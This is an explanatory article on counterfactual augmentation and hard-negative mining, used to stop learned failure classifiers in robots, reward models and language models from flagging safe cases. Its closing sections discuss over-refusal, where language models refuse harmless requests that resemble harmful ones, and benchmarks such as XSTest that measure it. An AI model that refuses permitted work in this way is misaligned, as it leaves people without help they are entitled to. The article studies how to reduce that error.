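# Counterfactual Augmentation and Hard Negatives for Sharpening Learned Failure Boundaries

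## How a learned failure boundary comes to cover safe cases

Counterfactual augmentation and hard-negative mining are methods for correcting a machine-learning system that has learned to avoid too much. Such a system learns from failures. A robot learns from its falls and collisions, and a language model from harmful requests it should refuse. Each recorded failure also includes details that did not cause it, such as the furniture in the room or the wording of the request, and training can associate the failure with these details as easily as with the cause. The result is overbroad avoidance, in which the system treats safe cases as failures because they share harmless features with past ones. The remedies all supply better evidence of where the boundary between safe and unsafe cases lies. This evidence can come from altered copies of examples, safe cases that the system wrongly flags, examples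 of permitted behaviour, or people's answers about unclear cases.

A safety filter that blocks safe moves can keep a system from reaching its goals. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this effect in a simulated maze in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planning program steered a ball towards a goal, and a learned safety filter braked the ball whenever it rated the next move as dangerous. Without a filter, the ball got to 72% of the goals within its reach, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or a block. One filter cut contacts to 4% of runs, but the ball got to only 39% of the goals because the filter also kept stopping it on safe moves. With another filter, which the researchers had calibrated to the same rate of missed dangers, the ball again got to 72% of the goals, with contacts in 7% of runs.

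### What counts as a failure classifier

A failure classifier is any learned function that marks a state, an action, a trajectory (a whole run of states and actions) or a request as one to avoid. Most compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The failure boundary is the set of cases that score exactly at the threshold, and it separates the cases the classifier marks as unsafe from those it lets through.

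In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward which actions to take, the classifier usually takes the form of a cost or a constraint. The program has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, work with a stricter version that looks at single states. They set a violation function h(s) to −1 wherever the logged cost is zero and to 25 wherever it is positive, and then define the value of a state as

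V(s) = min over policies of [ max over all future steps t of h(s_t) ],

which is the worst violation that even the best policy would run into from there. If V(s) is zero or less, some way of acting stays safe for good. If it is positive, every way of acting fails sooner or later. The failure boundary lies where V changes sign, and since nobody can compute V exactly from a finite set of logs, the program learns an estimate of it, the "hazard critic".

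A failure detector for a robot has the narrower job of predicting failures in the near future. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot. They labeled a state unsafe if the run ended in a failure within the next H steps and safe otherwise. The detector learns the probability of getting through those H steps, and a filter adjusts the robot's next action when that probability falls too low.

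Labels of this kind can already mark safe states as unsafe. Half a second before a stumble, the robot may have been in a safe state and able to avoid it, but that state is still labeled "unsafe". Ju and colleagues therefore give an unsafe state less weight in training the further it is from the failure. Even so, doubling the horizon from 25 steps (half a second) to 50 tended to make the robot perform worse, partly because the filter became too restrictive on ground and under shoves that differed from those in training.

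In a language model, the failure classifier is often part of the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and whatever then determines whether it answers or declines is its failure classifier, which classifies requests instead of states. Testers can't plot this boundary and can only probe it one prompt at a time.

### Forty failures and a red cart

Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 40 failures and 60 safe trips. In every failure the floor was wet and a red cart was in view, and neither was true on any safe trip. The water made the robot slip, so wetness is the causal feature, the one that makes a case unsafe. The cart is an incidental feature, one that accompanied the failures but didn't cause them. Because the two features always appear together, the records alone aren't enough to determine which one caused the failures.

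Exactly four rules for what to avoid, using these two features, fit the records without a mistake: "wet", "cart", "wet or cart", and "wet and cart". A rule must classify four kinds of trip as safe or unsafe. The records label two of them (wet with a cart is unsafe, dry without one is safe), and a rule can classify each of the other two either way. The set of all candidate boundaries that agree with every label seen so far is the version space, and here it has four members. With n yes-or-no features that always changed together, 2^(2^n − 2) rules fit the records. That is 64 rules for three features and 16,384 for four, and a camera image has thousands of features.

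The four rules give different results once the robot meets new combinations. Suppose 100 of its next 150 trips are on dry floors, 30 of them past a cart, and 50 are on wet floors, 20 of them with no cart nearby.

| Rule for what to avoid | Safe dry trips marked unsafe | Dangerous wet trips let through |
|---|---|---|
| wet | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| cart | 30 of 100 | 20 of 50 |
| wet or cart | 30 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
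| wet and cart | 0 of 100 | 20 of 50 |

The records do not settle which rule training will produce, so the result depends on the biases of the training algorithm and on what the designers fear. Designers who fear an accident more than a needless stop will lean towards "wet or cart", the widest rule in the version space. Ju and colleagues deliberately build in this kind of caution by training several detectors on the same data and basing the final estimate on the most pessimistic one. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence, and it helps when the detectors disagree about a real danger. But when they disagree about a red cart only because the records do not show whether it is safe, the same caution causes a needless stop.

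Only a record in which one feature is present without the other can shrink the version space. One safe trip on a dry floor past a cart removes "cart" and "wet or cart". One failure on a wet floor with no cart removes "wet and cart", leaving only "wet". Another thousand failures on wet floors with a cart in view, or another thousand safe trips on dry floors without one, would remove nothing.

Ordinary use may not supply the missing record either. A robot that follows "wet or cart" stops at carts, so it never makes the safe dry trip past a cart that would refute its rule. A robot that follows "wet and cart" has an accident on the first wet floor without a cart, which reveals the mistake. Accidents tend to expose a rule that is too narrow, but a rule that is too broad can last indefinitely because the system avoids the cases that would correct it, so someone has to collect those cases deliberately.

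Unlike these records, real ones usually include a few dry trips past a cart, so the true rule fits them slightly better than its rivals do. The practical question is whether so few exceptions affect what the model learns.

### Two errors, and two meanings of "negative"

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that a classifier marks unsafe. For "wet or cart" it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Language-model researchers call this rate over-refusal. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier lets through, which for "wet and cart" is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The separate denominators matter because safe cases usually far outnumber unsafe ones. On a simulated drone task, Keswani and colleagues found that their hazard critic passed 25.7% of the unsafe steps, even though 94.4% of the steps it passed were safe.

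Papers define "false positive" in opposite ways, so comparing their error rates requires checking which class each one calls positive. Usually the positive is what a detector looks for, so a failure classifier's false positive is a false alarm. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) follows this usage. In Keswani and colleagues' tables, the positive is a step judged safe. Their false-positive rates of 0.125 to 0.257, on the three tasks where violations occurred, are therefore miss rates, and their false-negative rates of 0.092 to 0.324, on five tasks, are false-alarm rates. Ju and colleagues likewise label safe states 1 and unsafe states 0. Keswani and colleagues count a step as safe if no violation followed in that run, so both of their rates also reflect how well the robot acted after the step.

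"Negative" is also ambiguous. Many authors call a recorded failure a negative demonstration because it teaches what not to do. A hard negative, however, is a safe example that the failure classifier marks unsafe or nearly does, so "negative" there means "not a failure". The 40 slips on the wet floor are negative demonstrations, and a dry trip past a red cart is a hard negative for the rule "wet or cart". Advice to "add more negatives" can therefore mean adding failures or adding safe cases, which have quite different effects for the robot.

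### Measuring how far a boundary reaches

A false-alarm rate means little on its own, because anyone can lower it by moving the threshold and accepting more misses. One filter tested by Mootz and colleagues refused 66.8% of safe actions when allowed to miss 0.2% of dangerous ones, 30.2% when allowed to miss 2%, and only 4.1% when allowed to miss 20%. A comparison between two classifiers therefore has to use the same miss rate for both. At a 2% miss rate, their best filter refused 16.1% of safe actions, about half as many as the first filter, but at 20% there was no difference between the two.

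To limit the miss rate, Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from examples kept out of training. They took one dangerous action from each of 598 runs, ranked these actions by the classifier's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new dangerous action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. The guarantee covers only actions from that source. The calibration data came from random actions, and a planner that picks its actions deliberately may produce dangers of another kind.

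Designers may accept some false alarms as a safety margin, so only overbreadth beyond that margin is a fault. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation*, a language model writes the cost function for a simulated robot as code and revises it after feedback. One version for a box-pushing task marked 40% of safe samples as unsafe. The feedback was that this was too conservative and that the rate should be 10% to 30%. The revised code set the boundary at roughly 0.45 metres from a hazard and 0.60 metres from a pillar.

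Where the true unsafe region is known, as in a simulator, testers can compare it directly with the learned one using intersection over union. This is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match gives 1. On the delivery robot's 150 later trips, the rule "wet or cart" marks 80 as unsafe, including all 50 that are, and scores 50/80, or 0.63. The rule "wet and cart" marks 30, all correctly, but misses the other 20 and scores 30/50, or 0.60. The scores are almost the same even though the first rule marks 30 safe trips as unsafe and the second misses 20 unsafe ones, so testers also need the two error rates.

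No map of the true region exists for language models, so testers use safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest is a hand-written collection of such prompts (one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program), and OR-Bench is a much larger set generated with language models. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of these safe prompts that it refuses. Both collections also contain harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. The collections test only the kinds of resemblance to dangerous prompts that somebody thought to write down or generate.

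A more demanding test uses held-out pairs, each made up of a safe case and an unsafe case that differ in only one respect. Mootz and colleagues made 600 such pairs for their maze. The ball, the goal and the proposed action are the same in both scenes, but the position of the block differs. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and allows it in the safe one. Tossing a coin for each scene would separate a quarter of the pairs on average.

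One of the filters refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. It would have looked respectable if scored only on the dangerous scenes, since it caught 81% of them. But it separated no pairs, because the image features it relied on contained no information about the block. Giving the filter more examples cannot fix that. The best filter separated 86% of the pairs. Scoring both scenes of each pair exposes a classifier that is merely strict or merely lenient, so of these measures it best shows whether the classifier has learned the cause.

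### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Work on preference-based reward learning gave an early systematic demonstration that a model can score well on tests and still have learned a badly wrong rule. In this method, people compare pairs of trajectories, and a program fits a reward function r to their choices, so that the probability of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A is e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). A learned reward ranks behaviour, while a failure classifier separates failures from the rest, but both learn to tell bad from good from similar evidence, and both pick up incidental features in the same way.

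In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated preferences from known reward functions so that they could check what the program had learned. On three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons each, the learned rewards predicted the preferred trajectory in 93% to 98% of unseen pairs. Robots trained on those rewards succeeded in 1% to 60% of attempts, compared with 83% to 99% for robots trained on the true rewards. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the examples. The learned reward came to depend on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, and it was highest when the spoon was behind the patient's head.

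Tien and colleagues found that removing features with no influence on the true reward helped a lot in a simple reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, did affect the true reward but training had led the model to use it wrongly. Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 comparisons of the same kind raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching an itch only from 0% to 1%. They also tried to gather the missing evidence during training by repeatedly adding comparisons that involved new trajectories from the robot's current behaviour. After 50 rounds, test error was still low and performance was still poor. They present this as a preliminary exploration, so it does not show that asking for new evidence fails in general, but it does show that fresh data from the robot's own mistakes do not always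 fix the problem.

A program that maximises a learned reward tends towards cases where the reward is too high, so the errors that Tien and colleagues saw were errors of too little caution. A system that follows an overly strict failure classifier instead avoids the cases the classifier gets wrong, so the same confusion makes it too cautious, which may go unnoticed.

Later work has reproduced the problem and made some progress in reducing it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with deliberate false clues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops, so on successful runs still water coincides with having reached the goal. Learned rewards often relied on such clues. Choosing the most informative trajectories to rank raised the average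 score in one task from 8.7 to 17.7, but with five runs per method the statistical evidence is weak, and every method did badly in one of the six tasks. For reward models used to train language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies a response's length and style as features that can act as false clues.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* why this problem is hard to fix. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. If every question shows a large red box next to a small blue one, and the person always picks the large red one, the answers fit a preference for red as well as one for size. The researchers therefore have the person add a short reason, and they make the learned preference depend on the part of the trajectory's representation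 that matches it. On test data that broke the training correlations, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from the methods they compared it with.

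## Counterfactual variants: the method, its theory and its mixed results

The delivery robot's records contain no dry trip past a cart and no wet trip without one, and ordinary use may never add them. Counterfactual augmentation creates such records deliberately. To make a counterfactual variant, an editor copies a recorded example, changes only one feature and labels the copy from scratch.

### The editing procedure

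One of the 40 failures is a trip across a wet floor with a red cart in view. To make a variant, an editor dries the floor, in a simulator or with a mop, and leaves the cart, lighting and route unchanged. The new trip needs its own label, which has to come from running it or from a fresh judgement. An editor who assumes that dry means safe adds a guess about the cause of the failure to the data. A separate check catches edits that went wrong, such as a floor that is still damp. Finally, the model trains on both the original and the variant. The same steps apply to a request that a language model should refuse or to a robot's recorded trajectory.

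A counterfactual edit can change a causal feature, which flips the label, or an incidental feature, which keeps it. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, note that label-keeping edits stop a model from being too sensitive to a change, while label-flipping edits stop it from being too insensitive. Whether an edit corrects false alarms or misses also depends on the original record.

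| Starting record | Edit | Correct label of the variant | Rules it eliminates | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (wet, cart) | Dry the floor | Safe | "cart", "wet or cart" | False alarms |
| Failure (wet, cart) | Remove the cart | Unsafe | "cart", "wet and cart" | Misses |
| Safe trip (dry, no cart) | Wet the floor | Unsafe | "cart", "wet and cart" | Misses |
| Safe trip (dry, no cart) | Add a cart | Safe | "cart", "wet or cart" | False alarms |

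Safe variants are the useful ones for correcting overbroad avoidance. Drying the floor of a failed trip and adding a cart to a safe trip give the same result in this small example, but not in practice. An editor would add a cart only if they already suspected it mattered. Drying the floor requires no such suspicion, because it keeps the cart, the lighting, the time of day and every other detail of the failure in a trip that is now safe, which is evidence that they are harmless. This is useful when there are thousands of incidental features, but it also creates the method's main weakness, because the editor may leave a real cause unchanged along with the harmless details.

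### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to do this editing by hand, turning positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse. The workers had to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision per review, which left 2,440 pairs. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

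The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on unseen reviews. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, and BERT is a neural network already trained on a large body of text.

| Classifier and training reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear, 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear, 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% |
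| BERT, 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 88.5% | 95.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. It had learned to rely on genre words, with "horror" among its most negative weights and "romantic" among its most positive. Workers had no reason to remove these words, so in the combined data each horror review appears once with each label, and the word no longer helps predict the label. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points compared with training on the same number of unedited reviews.

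The benefit also extended to other kinds of text. Five classifiers were each tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons they did better when trained on the mixture than on a same-sized set of unedited reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

Their other task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Workers revised either sentence, three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs correctly classified only 54.3% of the test pairs with revised premises. When trained on 8,300 pairs, four-fifths of them edited, it classified 64.6% correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's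 benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the edited training and test pairs under the same instructions.

One known shortcut is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, even though the hypothesis doesn't determine it. A small network given only the hypothesis still got 69% of the original test pairs right. After training on the edited mixture, it got 44%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels.

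When two workers in this study revised the same review, the places both changed made up only 25.5% of the places either changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. A review usually contains many words that bear on its verdict, and an editor changes only some of them.

### Why false clues survive a few exceptions

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later proposed a causal account in the form of a small linear model. A hidden common cause z influences two features, but only x₁ influences the outcome y:

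x₁ = b·z + u₁,  x₂ = c·z + u₂,  y = a·x₁ + u_y

The u terms are independent random noise. If a program measures both features exactly and fits y by least squares, it gives x₁ the weight a and the incidental feature x₂ the weight zero, even though x₂ is correlated with y.

This changes when the program measures the causal feature imperfectly. With measurement noise of variance σ_ε² on x₁, the weight on x₂ becomes

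a·b·c·σ_ε²·σ_z² / [σ_z²(b²σ₂² + c²σ₁²) + σ₁²σ₂² + σ_ε²(c²σ_z² + σ₂²)],

where σ_z², σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of z, u₁ and u₂. If a, b, c and all the variances equal 1, the weights are 0.6 on the cause and 0.2 on the incidental feature, instead of 1 and 0. The incidental feature earns its weight because it carries information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the measurement lost. More data of the same kind would only estimate these wrong weights more precisely.

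Text has no literal measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect internal representation of a text has the same effect. If they are right, a few dry trips past a cart in the delivery robot's records may not be enough to stop the robot from relying on the cart, because the cart would still have some predictive value if the robot's camera detects water poorly.

Editing solves this by removing the correlation between the features. When someone sets x₁ by hand, z no longer influences it, so x₂ is uncorrelated with the outcome and gets a weight of zero, even if the measurement of x₁ stays noisy. The researchers compare editing a review to this kind of intervention, but they concede that real text is much messier than their model.

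They tested one prediction by damaging the training data. If the words that editors change correspond to causal features, replacing those words with random ones should hurt most on unfamiliar kinds of text. It did for a linear classifier trained on the damaged film reviews, which lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the unedited words instead, the classifier lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp. The pattern disappeared when an algorithm, instead of a person, picked the important words by measuring what a trained network relied on. On the inference task, the prediction held only in part, because damaging the unedited words also lowered accuracy on other datasets, though by far less than damaging the edited ones.

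### Causes that nobody edited

The account so far assumes that editors change everything that matters. Joshi and He analysed what happens when they don't. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example has two groups of features. The robust features x_r keep the same relation to the label everywhere, and the relation of the spurious features x_s can change between training and use. They correspond roughly to causal and incidental features. Both follow normal distributions centred on a multiple of the label:

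x_r | y ~ N(y·μ_r, σ_r²·I),  x_s | y ~ N(y·μ_s, σ_s²·I)

A linear model fitted by least squares to unlimited data of this kind has the weights

ŵ = Cov(x, x)⁻¹·μ, where μ = [μ_r, μ_s].

If the variances are 1 and both mean vectors have length 1, ŵ = [μ_r/3, μ_s/3]. The model relies on the two groups equally, since nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An edit adds a vector z to the example and flips its label, so (x, y) becomes (x + z, −y), with z = [y·z_r, y·z_s]. The best edit leaves the spurious features alone (z_s = 0) and moves the robust ones to the centre of the opposite class (z_r = −2μ_r). Each value of the spurious features then occurs once with each label, their correlation with the label vanishes, and the weights after training on originals and variants are

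ŵ_c = [Σ_r⁻¹·μ_r, 0],

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the robust features. Under the same simplifying assumptions this equals [μ_r/2, 0], which is the ideal model. Nobody had to identify the spurious features to get there.

Now split the robust features into x_r1, which editors change, and x_r2, which they leave alone. Each value of x_r2 also occurs once with each label. The argument that eliminated the spurious features applies to x_r2 word for word, and the weights become

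ŵ_inc = [μ_r1/(1 + a), 0, 0], where a = ‖μ_r1‖²

is the share of the robust signal that the editors changed. The model ignores a real cause because the edited data present it as irrelevant. Joshi and He give an example from inference. The premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. If editors always make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to check only the verb, and it will then accept a hypothesis about three children.

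Such narrow edits can be worse than none if they cover too little. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions, on test data in which the spurious features have no relation to the label. Without augmentation the error is 1/6, and they conclude that narrow edits do worse than this if a is below about 0.767. However, their proof omits the correlation between x_r1 and x_r2 that their own test data imply. With that term restored, the error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which equals 1/6 at a = 1/2. Their conclusion therefore still holds with a lower threshold, and edits in this model help only if they cover more than half of the causal signal.

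A weaker spurious signal makes the requirement stricter. If the signal has squared length s instead of 1, the same algebra puts the break-even point at a = 1/(1 + s). With s = 1/4, editors would have to cover 80% of the causal signal. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem with a different classifier and a different measure, the angle between the learned weights and the ideal ones. For features with unit variance, its formulas imply the same break-even point. Fan, Chen and colleagues call the effect "myopia" and expect it to matter more in inference than in judging reviews, because an inference can fail in more ways than an editor is likely to cover.

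### Tests of narrow edits

To see whether real models behave like the linear one, Joshi and He sorted the edited inference pairs by type of edit, such as inserting words, replacing single words, rewriting short phrases or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. For the baseline, they trained it on 1,400 unedited pairs.

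| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Phrase rewrites | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions or on word replacements raised accuracy on the type used in training and usually lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts. Training on phrase rewrites instead raised accuracy on insertions and word replacements, probably because the category is broad enough to include many such changes, but slightly lowered accuracy on phrase rewrites, from 76.8% to 75.3%. Accuracy on the negation test fell from 69.3% to 55.0%. The test has only 80 examples, so the 55.0% is imprecise, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

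Two follow-up results suggest how to limit the damage. Accuracy on an unrelated inference dataset rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Most of the harm also disappeared when edits of one type made up only 10% of 7,000 training pairs. The model trained with insertions then got 80.4% on word replacements, against 79.9% for the baseline, but it lost most of its advantage on insertions, which shrank to about one point.

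Editing can also create false clues. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a true statement false, so many edited pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are labeled "contradiction". The edits strengthened an association that already existed in the original data. On pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training data to 55.7% with edited data. A failure classifier could learn a similar false clue if editors always made harmful cases safe by adding the same reassuring phrase.

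### Comparisons at equal size and cost

Adding edited examples makes a dataset larger, and the extra size alone may explain any improvement. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) controlled for this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' inference data, on five samples of 8,300 unedited pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They then tested it on MNLI, a dataset whose sentences come from more varied sources. Training on the edited data gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the unedited samples of equal size. On examples with a misleading negation, it gave worse results than both.

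They suggest that the edited set's lower variety is a likely reason. It contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the unedited samples, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. If a targeted edit takes as long as writing a new example, they see no obvious reason to collect edits for training. They still recommend edited pairs for testing, where the narrow difference between two cases is an advantage.

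Huang and colleagues summarise a compatible result from *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), which studied yes-or-no questions about a passage. When an edit cost as much as a new example, edited data did about as well as unedited data of the same size, or worse. The method was worthwhile only when edits were much cheaper.

Whether edited data helps seems to depend on both dataset size and model strength. Joshi and He found that edited inference data helped on MNLI with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but unedited data did better beyond that. With BERT, edited and unedited data performed about the same (60.2% and 59.7%), but with the stronger RoBERTa, edited data did worse (70.0% against 73.8%). A model trained on a great deal of text may already have learned most of what the edits could add.

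Fan and colleagues did not find this pattern. When they compared edited and unedited datasets of equal size, the edited data generally did better, even on inference, with one exception for a small network. They used the same edited pairs and the same MNLI test as Huang and colleagues, but their training procedure was different. Huang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings per dataset, while Fan and colleagues used fixed settings for each model. Neither paper shows that this difference explains the disagreement. At best, editing inference data gives a modest advantage that depends on the details of training.

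### More false alarms on harmless posts

Film reviews and inference pairs are not examples of failures to avoid, and overall accuracy does not show the balance between false alarms and misses. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied a real failure classifier, which flags sexist posts or hate speech. They tested it on hateful and harmless tweets containing gendered words or words for social groups, and on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases written to expose errors. The table compares BERT trained on original posts with BERT trained on a mix of original and edited posts.

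| Task and test set | False-alarm rate, original → with edits | Miss rate, original → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

The sexism test set had 1,046 harmless tweets, so the edits raised the number wrongly flagged from about 170 to about 390. Editors had only turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones, so all the sexism edits were safe counterparts, which should have lowered that number.

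Narrow editing is one possible explanation. A sexist post mentions gender and demeans people for it. An editor can make the post harmless by replacing the gendered word, which is often the easiest change. The original and the variant then differ only in that word, so a classifier can fit both by flagging the word itself. Only an edit that removes the insult but keeps the word would show that the word alone is harmless. Sen and colleagues similarly argue that edits to identity terms lead the classifier to rely on those terms and neglect their context. Such a classifier would wrongly flag, among others, people who use the same terms to report abuse or describe their own experience of it.

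The exception in the last row fits this account. When Sen and colleagues looked at cases that the classifier got right only when trained on edited data, they found statements of affection for minorities. Most of the hate-speech edits had changed emotion words, so the group's name stayed in both versions. Yet the same classifier produced more false alarms on tweets, so the type of edit can't be the whole explanation.

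The comparison also doesn't hold the miss rate fixed, and misses fell sharply in every row. The sum of the two error rates fell from 0.80 to 0.70 for sexist tweets and from 0.80 to 0.67 for hateful tweets, so the classifiers got better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. Some of the added false alarms might disappear if the threshold were reset to give the old miss rate. But a developer who adds edited data and leaves the threshold alone may get a classifier that flags more harmless posts than before.

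Mixing types of edit helped in part. Sen and colleagues compared editing identity and gender terms, editing general features (for example, by adding a negation), and an equal mixture of the two. On HateCheck, editing only identity and gender terms gave the highest false-alarm rates for both tasks. For hate speech, the mixture reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score. On real tweets, the ranking of the three was unclear.

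### Wider edits and added training constraints

If narrow edits are the problem, editors could make broader ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the rule of minimal change and had a language model produce rewrites that resemble the original but vary more in wording. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites outperformed those trained on people's minimal edits. However, broader edits make the comparison less controlled, because the more an editor changes, the harder it is to tell which change flipped the label.

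Another approach keeps the edits and changes the training. Fan and colleagues start from the observation that original and edited data have complementary faults. Original data support every cause but also the false clues, while edited data remove the false clues along with any unedited causes. Their training objective adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss L_P:

L = L_P + α·L_IRM + β·L_OCD

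L_IRM treats the original and edited examples as two environments and penalises the model if rescaling its output would improve its fit in either one. This is meant to favour features that predict the label equally well in both. For each pair of original and edited sentences, L_OCD penalises differences between the parts of their internal representations that have no effect on the predicted label, on the assumption that these parts represent the content the editor left unchanged. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties.

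The penalties raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points. With human edits, RoBERTa improved from 91.6% to 93.0% on reviews and from 71.0% to 72.7% on inference. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came with automatic edits, but RoBERTa reached 90.3% when trained on unedited reviews alone. The penalties therefore recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost with automatic edits.

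In one of their examples, a review calls a film predictable and then praises its style and depth. RoBERTa trained on original reviews rated it positive with 99% confidence. After training on edited reviews, it rated the review narrowly negative. Adding the penalties restored the correct positive rating, with 78% confidence. Editors had mostly swapped emotional words and left sentence structure alone, so the model had learned to neglect words like "but". *PairCFR* (2024) takes a related approach. It trains a model on pairs of original and edited text using contrastive learning, which compares the internal representations of examples.

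### Edits written by language models

Automatic editing used to be a poor substitute for people. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues compared people's edits with the output of four programs designed to reverse the sentiment of a text. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 83.3% with people's edits, 80.0% with an equal number of unedited reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the programs' edits. Modern language models write far more fluent edits at little cost, so the objection that an edit is as expensive as a new example no longer holds. However, these edits don't necessarily cover all the causes.

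*SALAD* (2025) describes one such method. A program finds the parts of speech that a classifier's accuracy depends on most, and a language model then makes minimal changes to words of those kinds to reverse the label. If the classifier has learned to rely on a false clue, the program may direct the edits to the wrong words. Kaushik and colleagues found that words selected by an algorithm did not behave like words selected by people, which gives some reason for concern.

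Checking labels is also more important when a language model writes the edits, because it may return a fluent text whose original label is still correct. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) studies how to choose a model that can reliably judge whether the label has flipped. A wrong label is particularly harmful here because a model trained on the pair learns that a real cause makes no difference.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (January 2026) trained classifiers with edits that language models had written in several languages, then tested them on examples that people had edited. The edits generally improved accuracy in every language when the task was sorting sentences by topic. For inference, they consistently lowered accuracy in English, but training on edits in several languages at once improved it noticeably in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The English results suggest that the findings of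 earlier experiments still hold, in which edits helped with simpler judgements but did little or no good for inference. The gains in the other three languages may mean that edits remain useful where a model has had less text to learn from, much as Joshi and He found with small datasets and weaker models.

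## Safe counterparts of harmful requests in language-model training

A language model that learns to refuse harmful requests can also learn to refuse harmless requests that share some of their wording. To correct this, developers remove the harmful intent from a request, keep the rest, and train the model to answer the edited version.

### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also pairs refusal with making a video, endorsing a product and opening with "Can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these harmless, incidental features of a harmful request "refusal triggers".

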